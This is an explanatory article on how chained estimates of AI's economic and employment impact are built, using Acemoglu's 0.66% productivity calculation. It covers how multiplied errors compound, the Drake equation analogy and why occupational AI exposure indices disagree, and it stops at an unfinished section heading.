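# How errors compound when AI impact estimates are chained across sources

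## How a chained estimate of AI's economic impact is built

Many estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth or employment are made by multiplying figures from different studies. An economist takes the share of work that AI could affect from one study, the share of firms or workers likely to use it from a second, and the gain where people do use it from a third. The product is a chained estimate, and each quantity multiplied is a link. Economists use this method because they cannot measure the total effect directly. They can time a worker with and without a chatbot, but they cannot make the same comparison for a national economy.

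One of the best-known chained estimates is also one of the lowest. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the effect of AI on US total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy gets out of its labour and capital, at no more than 0.66% over ten years. The calculation fits on one line:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

The 20% is the share of US work, measured by pay, that AI could affect. Of that work, Acemoglu assumes that firms will find 23% worth handing to AI within ten years. Where they do, labour costs fall by 27%, and labour makes up about 53% of the cost of the work. (Acemoglu prints only the product of the last two numbers, 14.4%; the 53% follows by division.)

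### The terms

A task is a unit of work within an occupation, such as drafting a letter. Most researchers take their task lists from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses an edition that lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could affect a task or occupation, whether or not anyone uses it there. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. They don't predict when employers will adopt the technology.

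A chained estimate needs an adoption rate, which is the share of firms, workers, tasks or hours in which AI is in use. The rate depends heavily on the unit. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites US evidence that fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms accounted for 18% of employment. Either figure could be used as the adoption rate, and the second is more than three times the first.

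The task-level gain is the time or cost saved, or the output added, when AI does a task or helps with it. Economists often prefer to express such effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of productivity with respect to AI spending were 0.1, a firm that spent 10% more on AI would see productivity rise by about 1%. Estimating an elasticity requires data on firms or workers who use AI in different amounts, but the experiments used in most chains compare people who have a tool with people who do not. That comparison yields a single percentage gain, which most chains use.

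Two measures of productivity appear at the end of the chain. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital together. A bakery that installs a second oven will probably bake more loaves per hour of work, which raises its labour productivity, but its TFP may not change because it is also using more capital. Acemoglu notes that some commentators use "productivity" to mean output per worker and others use it to mean TFP, which is one reason to check which measure each forecast uses before comparing them.

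### Hulten's theorem

The step from tasks to the whole economy rests on Hulten's theorem. It holds that a small productivity gain in one activity raises the economy's TFP by the gain times that activity's share of the economy. With several activities the contributions add up:

TFP gain ≈ (s₁ × g₁) + (s₂ × g₂) + …

Here s is an activity's share of the economy and g is its productivity gain.

Suppose an economy has two activities, baking and delivery, which cost 80 and 20 out of a total of 100. If delivery becomes 5% cheaper, its cost falls from 20 to 19, and the total cost of delivering the same bread to the same customers falls from 100 to 99. The theorem also gives 20% × 5% = 1%. If baking also becomes 2% cheaper, that adds 80% × 2% = 1.6%, for a total of 2.6%. Each activity's share of total cost is an elasticity, so each 1% improvement in delivery raises total output by about 0.2%.

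Impressive results in individual tasks can coexist with a small national figure because the theorem weights each gain by the share of the economy in which it occurs. The theorem applies only to small gains, and a later section covers large ones.

In Acemoglu's version, the "activity" is the set of tasks that, within ten years, AI takes over or helps people do. Its share is 20% × 23% = 4.6%, its gain is the 14.4% cost saving, and the product is 0.66%. Acemoglu deliberately excludes improvements to tasks that machines already perform. He also excludes the possibility that AI changes how science is done, because he thinks large advances of that kind seem unlikely within a decade. The 0.66% also leaves out new tasks that AI might create.

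### Where Acemoglu's inputs come from

**Exposure (20%).** Acemoglu derived the first link from Eloundou and colleagues' "automation index", which scores how much of a task AI could perform and was coded with help from GPT-4. He averaged the scores up to occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of the US wage bill, so the 20% is a share of pay. Eloundou and colleagues' headline estimates instead count tasks, with about 15% of all US worker tasks within reach of a language model alone and between 47% and 56% within reach once developers build further software around it. The 20% also reflects judgements about old technology, because the scoring rubric was based on the GPT-3.5 family of models, which is now several generations out of date.

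**Share worth automating (23%).** Of the figures in the chain, this one is used furthest from its original context. Svanberg and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in January 2024. They studied only computer vision (systems that interpret images) and asked when a firm would save money by building such a system to do a worker's visual tasks. In their example, a bakery employs five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend roughly 6% of their time checking ingredients. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

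They repeated this comparison for 414 vision tasks across US non-farm businesses, and used a survey of people familiar with each task to find how accurate a system would have to be. At the costs of the time, it would be worthwhile for firms to automate tasks that account for 23% of pay for vision work. All vision work made up only 1.6% of US non-farm pay.

Acemoglu applies the 23% to all exposed tasks, most of which don't involve images, and holds it constant for ten years. Both assumptions are open to question. Svanberg and colleagues think their economic model carries over to language systems, but they point out that language models generalise across settings much better than vision models and that firms usually have plenty of text to train them on. The 23% is also not a ten-year figure. In their simulations, the share passes half by 2026 if system costs fall by 50% a year, but is still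 below half in 2042 if costs fall by 10% a year. If a single system could serve every firm in the country that needed it, the share would already be 88%, although they doubt that vendors could reach that scale soon.

More recent work has revised this input in the other direction. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of the 2024 paper's five authors, lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. It finds that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for an individual firm, mostly through partial automation, and that the share rises sharply when many firms share a system. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, a share of 11% would give a TFP gain of 0.32%, and a share of 88% would give 2.5%.

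This chain uses the profitable share as its adoption rate instead of data from an adoption survey. Doing so assumes that within ten years firms will automate everything that is profitable to automate and nothing else.

**Labour cost saving (27%).** The third link is the average of two results from 2023, 40% and 14%. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing assignments to 453 college-educated professionals and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour.

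Noy and Zhang report a reduction in time, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues report an increase in output per hour. An agent who resolves 14% more issues per hour spends about 12% less time on each, so the average time saving is closer to 26%, and the final answer would be 0.64%. Mixing the two units makes little difference here because the chain uses time savings. It would matter in a chain built on output gains, because a 40% cut in time is a 67% rise in output per hour, which would make the average about 40%.

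The average also leaves out some of the studies' findings. MIT News reported that independent evaluators rated the output of ChatGPT users 18% higher in quality, an improvement the chain doesn't count. However, neither experiment reached the 50% time saving that Eloundou and colleagues' main rubric requires for a task to count as exposed, which suggests that the people scoring tasks expected larger time savings than these early trials found.

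Later evidence points to a smaller average gain. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled the available studies, which varied widely in their results. Their preferred estimate is a 17% increase in productivity. If that figure refers to output per hour, it corresponds to a time saving of about 15%, and Acemoglu's chain would give roughly 0.36%.

**Labour's share of costs (53%).** The experiments measured workers' time, but a task also uses buildings, equipment and software, and AI does not make those cheaper. Acemoglu therefore multiplied the 27% saving by labour's share of each industry's costs, which gives an average overall saving of 14.4%.

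### Why the published figure changed

The headline ceiling is 0.71% in the April 2024 draft and 0.66% in the article that the journal *Economic Policy* published online in October 2024 and in print in its 2025 volume. The 0.71% figure is from the draft's abstract, as quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

Neither abstract lists the inputs, but arithmetic narrows down which one changed. The 23% comes from a published paper and the 27% is a plain average of two others, so neither left much room for revision. The other two links, exposure and the labour share, are Acemoglu's own calculations. If exposure stayed at 20%, the April figure implies an overall cost saving of 15.4% instead of 14.4%, which means a labour share of about 57% instead of 53%. If the labour share stayed the same, exposure must have been about 21.4%. A change in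 the labour share seems more likely, though the abstracts don't give enough information to confirm it. Either way, revising one link by a few percentage points moved the result by 7%.

Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is probably too high. The article calls the tasks in the experiments easy to learn, because they had a clear measure of success and the right answer did not depend much on context. Acemoglu estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy in this sense, and assumes that gains on the harder 27% will be a quarter as large. The average gain then falls to 73% + (27% × ¼), or about 80% of what it was, and 0.66% becomes 0.53%. Acemoglu calls the assumptions behind this adjustment speculative. Adding another, larger experimental result, or allowing for cheaper computer chips, raises the estimate to around 0.9%.

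### Ten-year totals and annual rates

Some forecasters publish the total effect over a decade and others the effect per year. To convert a ten-year total G into an annual rate g, take the tenth root:

g = (1 + G)^(1/10) − 1

Dividing a small ten-year total by ten gives a close enough annual rate. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.066% a year (Acemoglu gives approximately 0.064%). For large totals, dividing by ten overstates the annual rate because growth compounds. An economy that doubles in ten years grows by 7.2% a year, not 10%.

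Comparing an annual rate with a ten-year total can hide most of a disagreement. Acemoglu cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5% a year to US productivity growth for ten years. That compounds to 16% over the decade, more than twenty times Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66%. Comparing the 1.5% directly with the 0.66% makes the difference look like about two to one.

Confusing TFP with gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, can cause a similar error. When TFP rises, firms tend to invest more, and the extra capital raises output further. Acemoglu therefore estimates larger gains for GDP than for TFP: 0.93–1.16% over ten years if investment keeps pace with productivity, and up to about 1.4–1.56% if investment responds as it did to earlier automation. The same calculation can therefore produce several quite different figures for the "effect of AI", all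 of them correct.

### The chain for jobs

Employment estimates use a similar chain. The analyst multiplies the share of jobs exposed to AI by the share of those jobs that AI will displace, and then by the number of workers. Hulten's theorem is not needed because the result is a number of people, not a change in output. The share of exposed jobs that AI will displace is difficult to estimate because researchers measure exposure and profitability for tasks, not whole jobs.

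Svanberg and colleagues find that 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one task exposed to computer vision, and that 8% include at least one that the employer would find worth automating. In an economy of 100 million workers, 8% is 8 million people. But vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation that has them, so few of those 8 million would lose all of their work. Measured by pay, the tasks worth automating account for 0.4% of the total, equivalent to about 400,000 workers at average wages. Two figures from the same page of the paper thus give job counts that differ by a factor of twenty. Svanberg and colleagues consider pay the more relevant measure.

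This distinction is easily lost in retelling. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024), a summary from the MIT research initiative where one of the paper's authors leads a group, describes the finding as one-quarter of potential tasks "and jobs" being displaced in the near term. The original figure was 23% of the pay for vision tasks, or less than half a percent of all pay, but the summary's wording reads like a forecast for a quarter of jobs.

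An estimate that chains exposure, displacement and headcount leaves out newly created jobs, so even a careful count of displaced work can't be used as a forecast of employment. Svanberg and colleagues point out that private-sector establishments in the US shed about 11% of their jobs each year between 2017 and 2019, yet employed more people at the end of the period because they and others created new jobs.

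Chains of this kind are used in policy debate. *The last mile problem in AI*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute Brookings, uses the vision estimates to argue that the cost of adapting AI to each business will slow its spread. It reports that 80% of computer vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, but that only 23%, measured by pay, are both feasible and cost-effective. It also treats vision as similar enough to language models for the economic effects to be alike. Because the 23% already accounts for feasibility, multiplying the two percentages to get 18% would count the same obstacle twice.

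## How errors combine when estimates are multiplied

Swapping one input in Acemoglu's chain moved the answer from 0.66% to as little as 0.32% or as much as 2.5%. In practice, all the inputs are uncertain at once. The uncertainty of the product depends on how large each input's error is and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

### Small errors

When estimates are multiplied, the useful measure of error is the relative error, which is the error as a fraction of the true value. If the true exposure share is 20% and a study estimates 22%, the error is 2 percentage points and the relative error is 10%. A relative error in one estimate carries over unchanged to the product, so this one makes the final answer 10% too high, whatever the values of the other estimates in the chain.

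Errors in two links can reinforce or offset each other. If one link is 10% too high and the other 5% too high, the product is 15.5% too high. If the second is 5% too low instead, the product is only 4.5% too high. When the errors are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to another, some cancelling is likely, and the squares of the relative errors approximately add:

r ≈ √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

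Each r here is a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically fall from their mean) divided by the mean.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, apply this rule to the carbon emissions from training 5,227 AI models. They multiply the amount of computation, the hardware and data centre energy use per unit of computation, and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. If the relative errors in these factors are 30%, 20% and 10%, their squares (0.09, 0.04 and 0.01) add up to 0.14, and the combined error is the square root of that, about 37%. Computation contributes 64% of the sum of squares (0.09 out of 0.14), energy use 29% and electricity 7%. When Wang and colleagues simulated errors of these sizes, they found shares of 66%, 27% and 7%.

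The errors are squared before they are added, so the least certain estimate has a disproportionate effect on the combined error. Halving the 30% error would cut the combined error from 37% to 27%, while removing the 10% error would only cut it to 36%.

The rule is an approximation, but an exact version exists for two links. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, restate a result by the statistician Leo Goodman. For independent quantities x and y, with means E and variances V (the variance is the standard deviation squared):

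V(xy) = E(x)²V(y) + E(y)²V(x) + V(x)V(y)

Dividing by the square of the two means multiplied together turns this into relative errors:

r² = r₁² + r₂² + r₁²r₂²

The approximate rule drops the last term. This hardly matters for two errors of 20%, where the rule gives a combined error of 28.3% instead of 28.6%. For two errors of 100%, it gives 141% instead of 173%. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger also show that Goodman's formula holds without full independence, as long as the mean and variance of one quantity stay the same whatever value the other takes.

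### Large errors

For large errors, even an exact standard deviation can mislead. For some of the AI models that Wang and colleagues studied, little more than the model's size is public, and the rule gives an uncertainty of ±90% to ±150%. Taken literally, ±150% puts the lower bound on emissions below zero, which would mean that training the model removed carbon from the air. Wang and colleagues also describe the same uncertainty as roughly a two- to threefold variation, which makes more sense for a quantity that can't be negative.

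Such errors are better measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition. On that scale, a figure twice the true value and a figure half of it are equally far off. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001), in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*, explain that many independent influences produce a normal distribution, or bell curve, when their effects add. When the effects multiply, the result is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

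In this example, an analyst chains four estimates and is 90% sure that each true value lies between half and twice its central figure, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The example's numbers are made up, and a later section covers error ranges from real AI studies.

| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed work as a share of all pay | 20% | 40% | 80% |
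| Share of exposed work in which firms use AI | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved where they use it | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Labour's share of the cost of that work | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Product | 0.06% | 1% | 16% |

In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so each link has a standard deviation of 0.69 ÷ 1.645 = 0.42 on the logarithmic scale. If the four errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is √4 × 0.42 = 0.84. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4. The analyst therefore knows the product to within a factor of 4, with a 90% range of 0.25% to 4%.

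With n links of this kind, the factor is 2 to the power √n, so uncertainty on a log scale grows more slowly than the number of links. This is why rough estimates made in several steps often turn out better than people expect.

The lognormal is only an approximation for shares, which can't exceed 100%. In the first row of the table, it gives about a 1.5% chance that more than 100% of work is exposed. The problem would be serious for a share with a central value of 80% or 90%, and the analyst should then choose a distribution that stops at 100%.

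### Errors that go the same way

The factor of 4 depends on the errors being independent, which they may not be. For example, if someone measures a room with a tape measure that has stretched by 2%, the length, width and height will each be about 2% too low, and the volume nearly 6% too low. Three independent errors of 2% would typically make the volume wrong by only about 3.5%.

A single error can push several links in a chained estimate in the same direction. If the same person judges which tasks are exposed to AI and how much time AI saves on them, optimism about the technology will raise both figures.

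Correlation measures how closely errors move together, from 0 for errors with no such tendency to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. If every pair of links has the same correlation ρ, and each link has variance σ² on the logarithmic scale, the variance of the four-link product is:

σ² × (4 + 12ρ)

The 12 comes from counting each of the six pairs of links twice. A correlation of 0.3 makes the bracket 7.6 instead of 4. The square root of 7.6 is 2.76, and 2 to the power 2.76 is about 6.8.

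| Errors in the four links | Product known within a factor of | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 0.25% to 4% | 1.43% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between each pair | 6.8 | 0.15% to 6.8% | 2.0% |
| All err together | 16 | 0.06% to 16% | 4.1% |

The median is 1% in every row. A correlation of 0.3 is modest and would be hard to detect with a handful of studies, but it raises the upper end of the range from 4% to 6.8%.

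The last row matches the result of multiplying together all the low ends in the earlier table, and separately all the high ends. Many reports build their "low" and "high" scenarios this way. If the errors are independent, the true value has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 16%, and the range from 0.06% to 16% has a 99.9% chance of containing it, rather than 90%.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that multiplying upper-bound values of independent inputs gives a more extreme upper bound for the product, and that the difference may be substantial. Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism. The problem has affected Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment guidelines lead to far more protection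 than its own criteria for acceptable risk call for.

Errors can also offset one another. A strict definition of exposure gives a smaller share of exposed work, but AI probably saves more time on the tasks that qualify. If both figures come from the same strict definition, the share will be too low and the gain too high, so the errors partly cancel when the two are multiplied. With a correlation of −0.2 between the errors in each pair of links, the four-link product would be known to within a factor of about 2.4. The errors may not offset if the links come from separate studies, since one study may use a broad definition of exposure while another measures gains only on tasks that suit AI well.

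### Mean, median and bias

The table gives a mean of 1.43% for a chain whose median is 1%. The mean is higher because the distribution is lopsided. Overestimating by a factor of 4 adds 3 percentage points to the estimate, while underestimating by the same factor removes only 0.75. Large overestimates therefore raise the mean without changing the median.

Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. The median is as likely to be too high as too low, while the mean is the figure a finance ministry would want when budgeting for the average outcome. Mixing them causes problems because each link's mean is about 9% above its median. Multiplying four medians gives 1%, and multiplying four means gives 1.43%, so one analyst could get a result 43% higher than another's from the same four studies without either making an arithmetic mistake.

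Bias is a separate problem. If each of the four links is 20% too high, the product is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 times the true value. A 20% error is well within a range of half to double, so no link would stand out when checked on its own.

Bias also builds up faster than random error as a chain gets longer. With nine links, a 20% bias in each would multiply the result by 5.2, while independent errors of a factor of 2 in each would give a 90% range of a factor of 8. With sixteen links, the bias would reach a factor of 18 and exceed the random error, which would be a factor of 16. Breaking a question into more steps therefore helps only if the steps are not all biased in the same direction.

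### When a product is valid

Even perfectly accurate numbers can give a wrong product if they don't fit together. Each link has to be conditional on the one before, which means that it must describe only the part that the previous link has picked out. Writing the links as fractions makes this easy to check:

(exposed pay ÷ all pay) × (pay for exposed work done with AI ÷ exposed pay) × (pay saved ÷ pay for exposed work done with AI) = pay saved ÷ all pay

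The bottom of each fraction cancels the top of the one before. If it doesn't, the result is not a share of anything.

Suppose that 40% of work is exposed to AI, and a survey finds that AI is used in 10% of all work, with all of that use in exposed work. The second link, the share of exposed work that uses AI, should be 10 ÷ 40 = 25%, and multiplying it by 40% gives 10%. An analyst who instead multiplies 40% by the survey's 10% gets 4%, which is too low because the survey figure already excludes work that isn't exposed.

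The links also have to share a population, a unit and a date. An adoption rate for firms, for example, does not fit an exposure share measured by pay, because firms that use AI tend to be larger than average. A chain that combines exposure scores from 2023, an adoption rate from 2026 and a gain measured on an older chatbot does not describe any single year. The mismatch may be small, but the individual studies' error ranges won't include it.

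Differences in population are often unavoidable. Applying a gain measured among customer-support agents to lawyers or nurses requires a further assumption. One way to handle that assumption is to make it a separate link in the chain, with its own error, as Acemoglu does with his allowance for tasks that are hard to learn.

### Why a product of averages can be wrong

Multiplying links that meet all of these conditions can still give the wrong answer if the links are averages over work that varies. For example, if workers use AI for 80% of the tasks in group A and 20% of those in an equally large group B, average adoption is 50%. The gain from using it averages 20% across the two groups but could be larger in either one.

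| | Gain in group A | Gain in group B | True average gain | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain where adoption is high | 30% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Larger gain where adoption is low | 10% | 30% | 7% | 10% |

In the first row, group A gains 80% × 30% = 24% and group B gains 20% × 10% = 2%, which average 13%. In the second, the groups gain 8% and 6%, which average 7%. Multiplying the two averages, 50% and 20%, gives 10% both times. Measuring those averages more precisely would not help, because both are already exact.

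Bohrnstedt and Goldberger give the general formula, in which C is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E(xy) = E(x)E(y) + C(x, y)

Here the covariance is plus 3 percentage points in the first row and minus 3 in the second. It describes how adoption and gains actually vary together across tasks, whereas the correlation in the four-link example describes errors in the analyst's estimates. Either can affect a chain without the other.

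The sign of the covariance is hard to guess. People have good reason to use AI first where it helps most, which would make the product of averages too low. But some of the largest gains may be in work where regulation, cost or confidentiality limits adoption, which would make the product too high. Acemoglu's chain applies a single average saving to all the work that firms automate, so it doesn't account for this covariance.

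The remedy is to multiply within each group and then add the results, as Hulten's theorem does with shares and gains. This requires estimates of adoption and gains for the same groups of tasks, and studies rarely measure both.

### What more studies can and cannot fix

Averaging over more studies reduces sampling error, which arises because a study observes only some workers, firms or tasks. Quadrupling the number of participants in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment would have halved its sampling error, and pooling several similar experiments has much the same effect.

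Pooling studies does not remove a definitional mismatch, which occurs when the studies measure something other than the quantity used in the chain. If the chain uses time saved on a task but the studies report extra output per hour, averaging fifty of them gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Mismatches in different directions may partly cancel, but the average then has no clear definition, so there is no way to tell which population or unit the next link should match.

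A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose that each study of a link has a random error of 20% and that all the studies share an error of 10%. The error of an average over k studies is:

√(20%² ÷ k + 10%²)

An estimate from one study has an error of 22%. Averaging four studies reduces the error to 14%, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 11%. With a hundred studies the error is still just over 10%, but an analyst who looks only at how closely the studies agree would put it at 2%.

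Model error lies in the multiplication itself. The chain may leave out an effect (as Acemoglu's does with new tasks), hold a share constant when it will change, or treat a large gain as small. More data on the existing links would not correct these errors.

Comparing a chained estimate with a known answer can show the combined effect of these errors, but not how much each one contributes. Wang and colleagues did this for models whose developers publish enough detail to calculate emissions well. They hid the exact hardware and running times, estimated the emissions again from the remaining information, and compared the results. The median error was 57%. It rose to 99% when they also hid the amount of computation and worked from the model's size, the chip family and the carbon intensity of the local electricity.

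They also checked their estimates against 292 models whose developers had disclosed total emissions. After they dropped unreliable disclosures and outliers, about 74% of their estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed figure. One of the larger misses was Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They estimated 1,010 tonnes, while Meta disclosed 1,900.

### The Drake equation

Astronomers have a much older chained estimate with the same weaknesses. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations there are in the Milky Way by multiplying seven quantities:

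- the number of stars that form each year
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets in each system that has planets
- the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
- the fraction of those on which intelligence develops
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable
- the number of years for which a detectable civilisation lasts

Published Drake equation estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Most are well above 1, which has led people to ask why astronomers have found no one (the Fermi paradox). *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle arises largely because researchers have almost always entered a single number for each quantity in the equation, as if they were certain of its value.

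Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, independently of the others. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

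The single-number calculation gives the correct mean, 100. But the median is only about 9, and the single number doesn't show that an empty galaxy is a fairly common outcome.

Sandberg and colleagues then estimated the uncertainty in the real equation in two ways. First, they drew each quantity at random from values that other researchers had published, which gave a mean of 53 million civilisations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance that the expected number is below one. Second, they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, which gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that the expected number is below one.

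The second result depends heavily on one link, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. The paper's estimate of the rate at which life arises has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other quantity, uncertainty about this link leaves a 41% chance that the expected number is below one. A critic could fairly object that the conclusion rests on a judgement about a single number. According to the paper, however, the exact centre of that estimate matters little, since raising the median rate ten-billion-fold has only a minor effect.

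The links in the equation are also defined inconsistently. Estimates of the number of habitable planets per system range from less than one in a trillion to more than one. Much of the disagreement is about whether certain requirements belong in that link or the next one, the fraction of those planets on which life begins. Combining strict estimates of the two links from different sources could therefore count the same obstacle twice. The first method runs the same risk because it draws every link at random from the literature, so part of its spread may come from mismatched definitions. The calculations also treat the links as uncorrelated. Sandberg and colleagues checked two processes that would break this assumption, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found a modest effect.

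Links in an economic chain are far less uncertain than the origin of life. In the four-link example the mean is 1.43 times the median, compared with more than 80 million times in Sandberg and colleagues' second calculation. They also found that the estimates for the most uncertain links fell furthest when they took into account that nobody has detected a civilisation. The median for the fraction of planets with life dropped by a factor of at least 7, while the median lifetime of a civilisation dropped by a factor of at most about 2. If measured productivity growth turned out far below a chained estimate, an economist should likewise revise the least certain link the most. With independent errors of 30%, 20% and 10%, about 64% of the correction on a logarithmic scale would go to the first link.

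## What occupational exposure indices measure and why they disagree

A chained estimate usually starts with an exposure figure, and analysts have many published ones to choose from. Most come from exposure indices, which score several hundred occupations by how much AI could affect them. Some occupations rank near the top of one index and near the bottom of another. Part of this disagreement is error, but much of it exists because researchers set out to measure different things.

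The indices also differ in form. A chained estimate needs the share of work exposed to AI, such as Acemoglu's 20%, but several well-known indices only show how exposed an occupation is compared with others.

### Indices based on activities, abilities and patents

An early index, from *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018), measures suitability for machine learning, the branch of AI in which software improves at a task through experience. Crowdworkers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The index averages these ratings for each activity and then for each occupation. Work scores highly if, for example, a computer can record the worker's actions and the results well enough to learn how one leads to the other.

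The occupation scores range from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, but half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50. Most jobs combine suitable and unsuitable tasks, so their average scores are close together, and a small change in the ratings can move an occupation a long way up or down the ranking.

Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, started from abilities instead. Their AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), published in 2021, links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, to 52 human abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. According to Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, about 2,000 gig workers judged how closely the applications relate to the abilities. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026),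 in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, apply the same method to robots and set out the formula:

score = (R₁w₁ + R₂w₂ + … + R₅₂w₅₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

R is how closely an ability relates to the technology, summed over all the applications. The weight w is the ability's importance in the occupation multiplied by the level the job requires. Rescaling then gives the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations.

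A high AIOE score means AI applications overlap with the abilities a job needs. It doesn't show whether AI would replace the workers or help them. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners are among the most exposed occupations, and dancers and construction helpers are among the least.

The International Labour Organization's research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares several methods, including one by the economist Michael Webb that uses patents instead of people's opinions. Webb searched for AI patents with keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET task descriptions. A patent for diagnosing disease, for instance, would raise the score of occupations whose tasks include diagnosing disease. A high score therefore means that inventors have patented a lot of AI for the occupation's tasks. However, many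 patents never become products, and much of the most important AI is unpatented.

An analyst can't use any of these three indices in a chained estimate without further assumptions. Multiplying an adoption rate by a score of 3.5 out of 5, or by one standard deviation, produces a meaningless number. The analyst could instead count the workers above a chosen cut-off, but the cut-off would largely determine the answer. For example, if "exposed" means the most exposed fifth of workers, the exposed share is 20% by definition.

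### Task rubrics for language models

Eloundou and colleagues score tasks directly, which brings their results closer to a share of work. Human raters and GPT-4 separately assigned tasks to levels:

- **E0:** a language model would not halve the time the task takes, or would reduce the quality of the result.
- **E1:** a language model alone would at least halve the time without loss of quality.
- **E2:** a language model alone would not halve the time, but additional software built on it could.

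Tasks that depend on image capabilities have their own label, E3, but count as E2 in the analysis. Eloundou and colleagues then calculate three scores for each occupation:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks at each level. If an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, with two at E1 and four at E2, its alpha is 20%, its beta 40% and its zeta 60%. Beta is the main version, but it isn't quite a share of tasks, so a beta of 40% could mean that four tasks in ten are exposed now, or that eight in ten would be if someone built the software.

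The half weight allows for the extra investment that E2 tasks require, and the results depend heavily on the weight chosen. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed on alpha, compared with 49% on zeta. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses GPT-4's ratings in a similar calculation. Occupations scoring above 50% employ 5.5 million Americans if E2 tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count for half, and 74.1 million if they count in full.

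Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much weight E2 tasks should get. That may be true for a general-purpose index, but in a chained estimate the right weight depends on the next link. If the adoption rate already accounts for the cost of building software, E2 tasks should count in full, because halving them would count that cost twice.

The ILO's own indices apply a similar method to an international list of occupations. The 2023 version relied mainly on GPT-4 to score tasks, while the 2025 version combined AI predictions with a survey of workers and expert reviews.

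Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) took AIOE and added a measure of complementarity, the potential for AI to assist workers instead of replacing them. They based this measure on O\*NET data about working conditions and the education, training and experience each job requires (Yu 2026, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*). AI might be able to do much of a judge's work, for example, but courts are unlikely to let it decide cases. The adjustment treats such occupations as less likely to lose work to AI than their exposure alone would suggest.

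This distinction matters when chaining estimates about jobs, where the next step is to estimate the share of exposed work that AI will displace. Estimates of productivity should not discount exposure in the same way, since AI also raises productivity when it saves time by assisting a worker.

### Scores from chatbot logs

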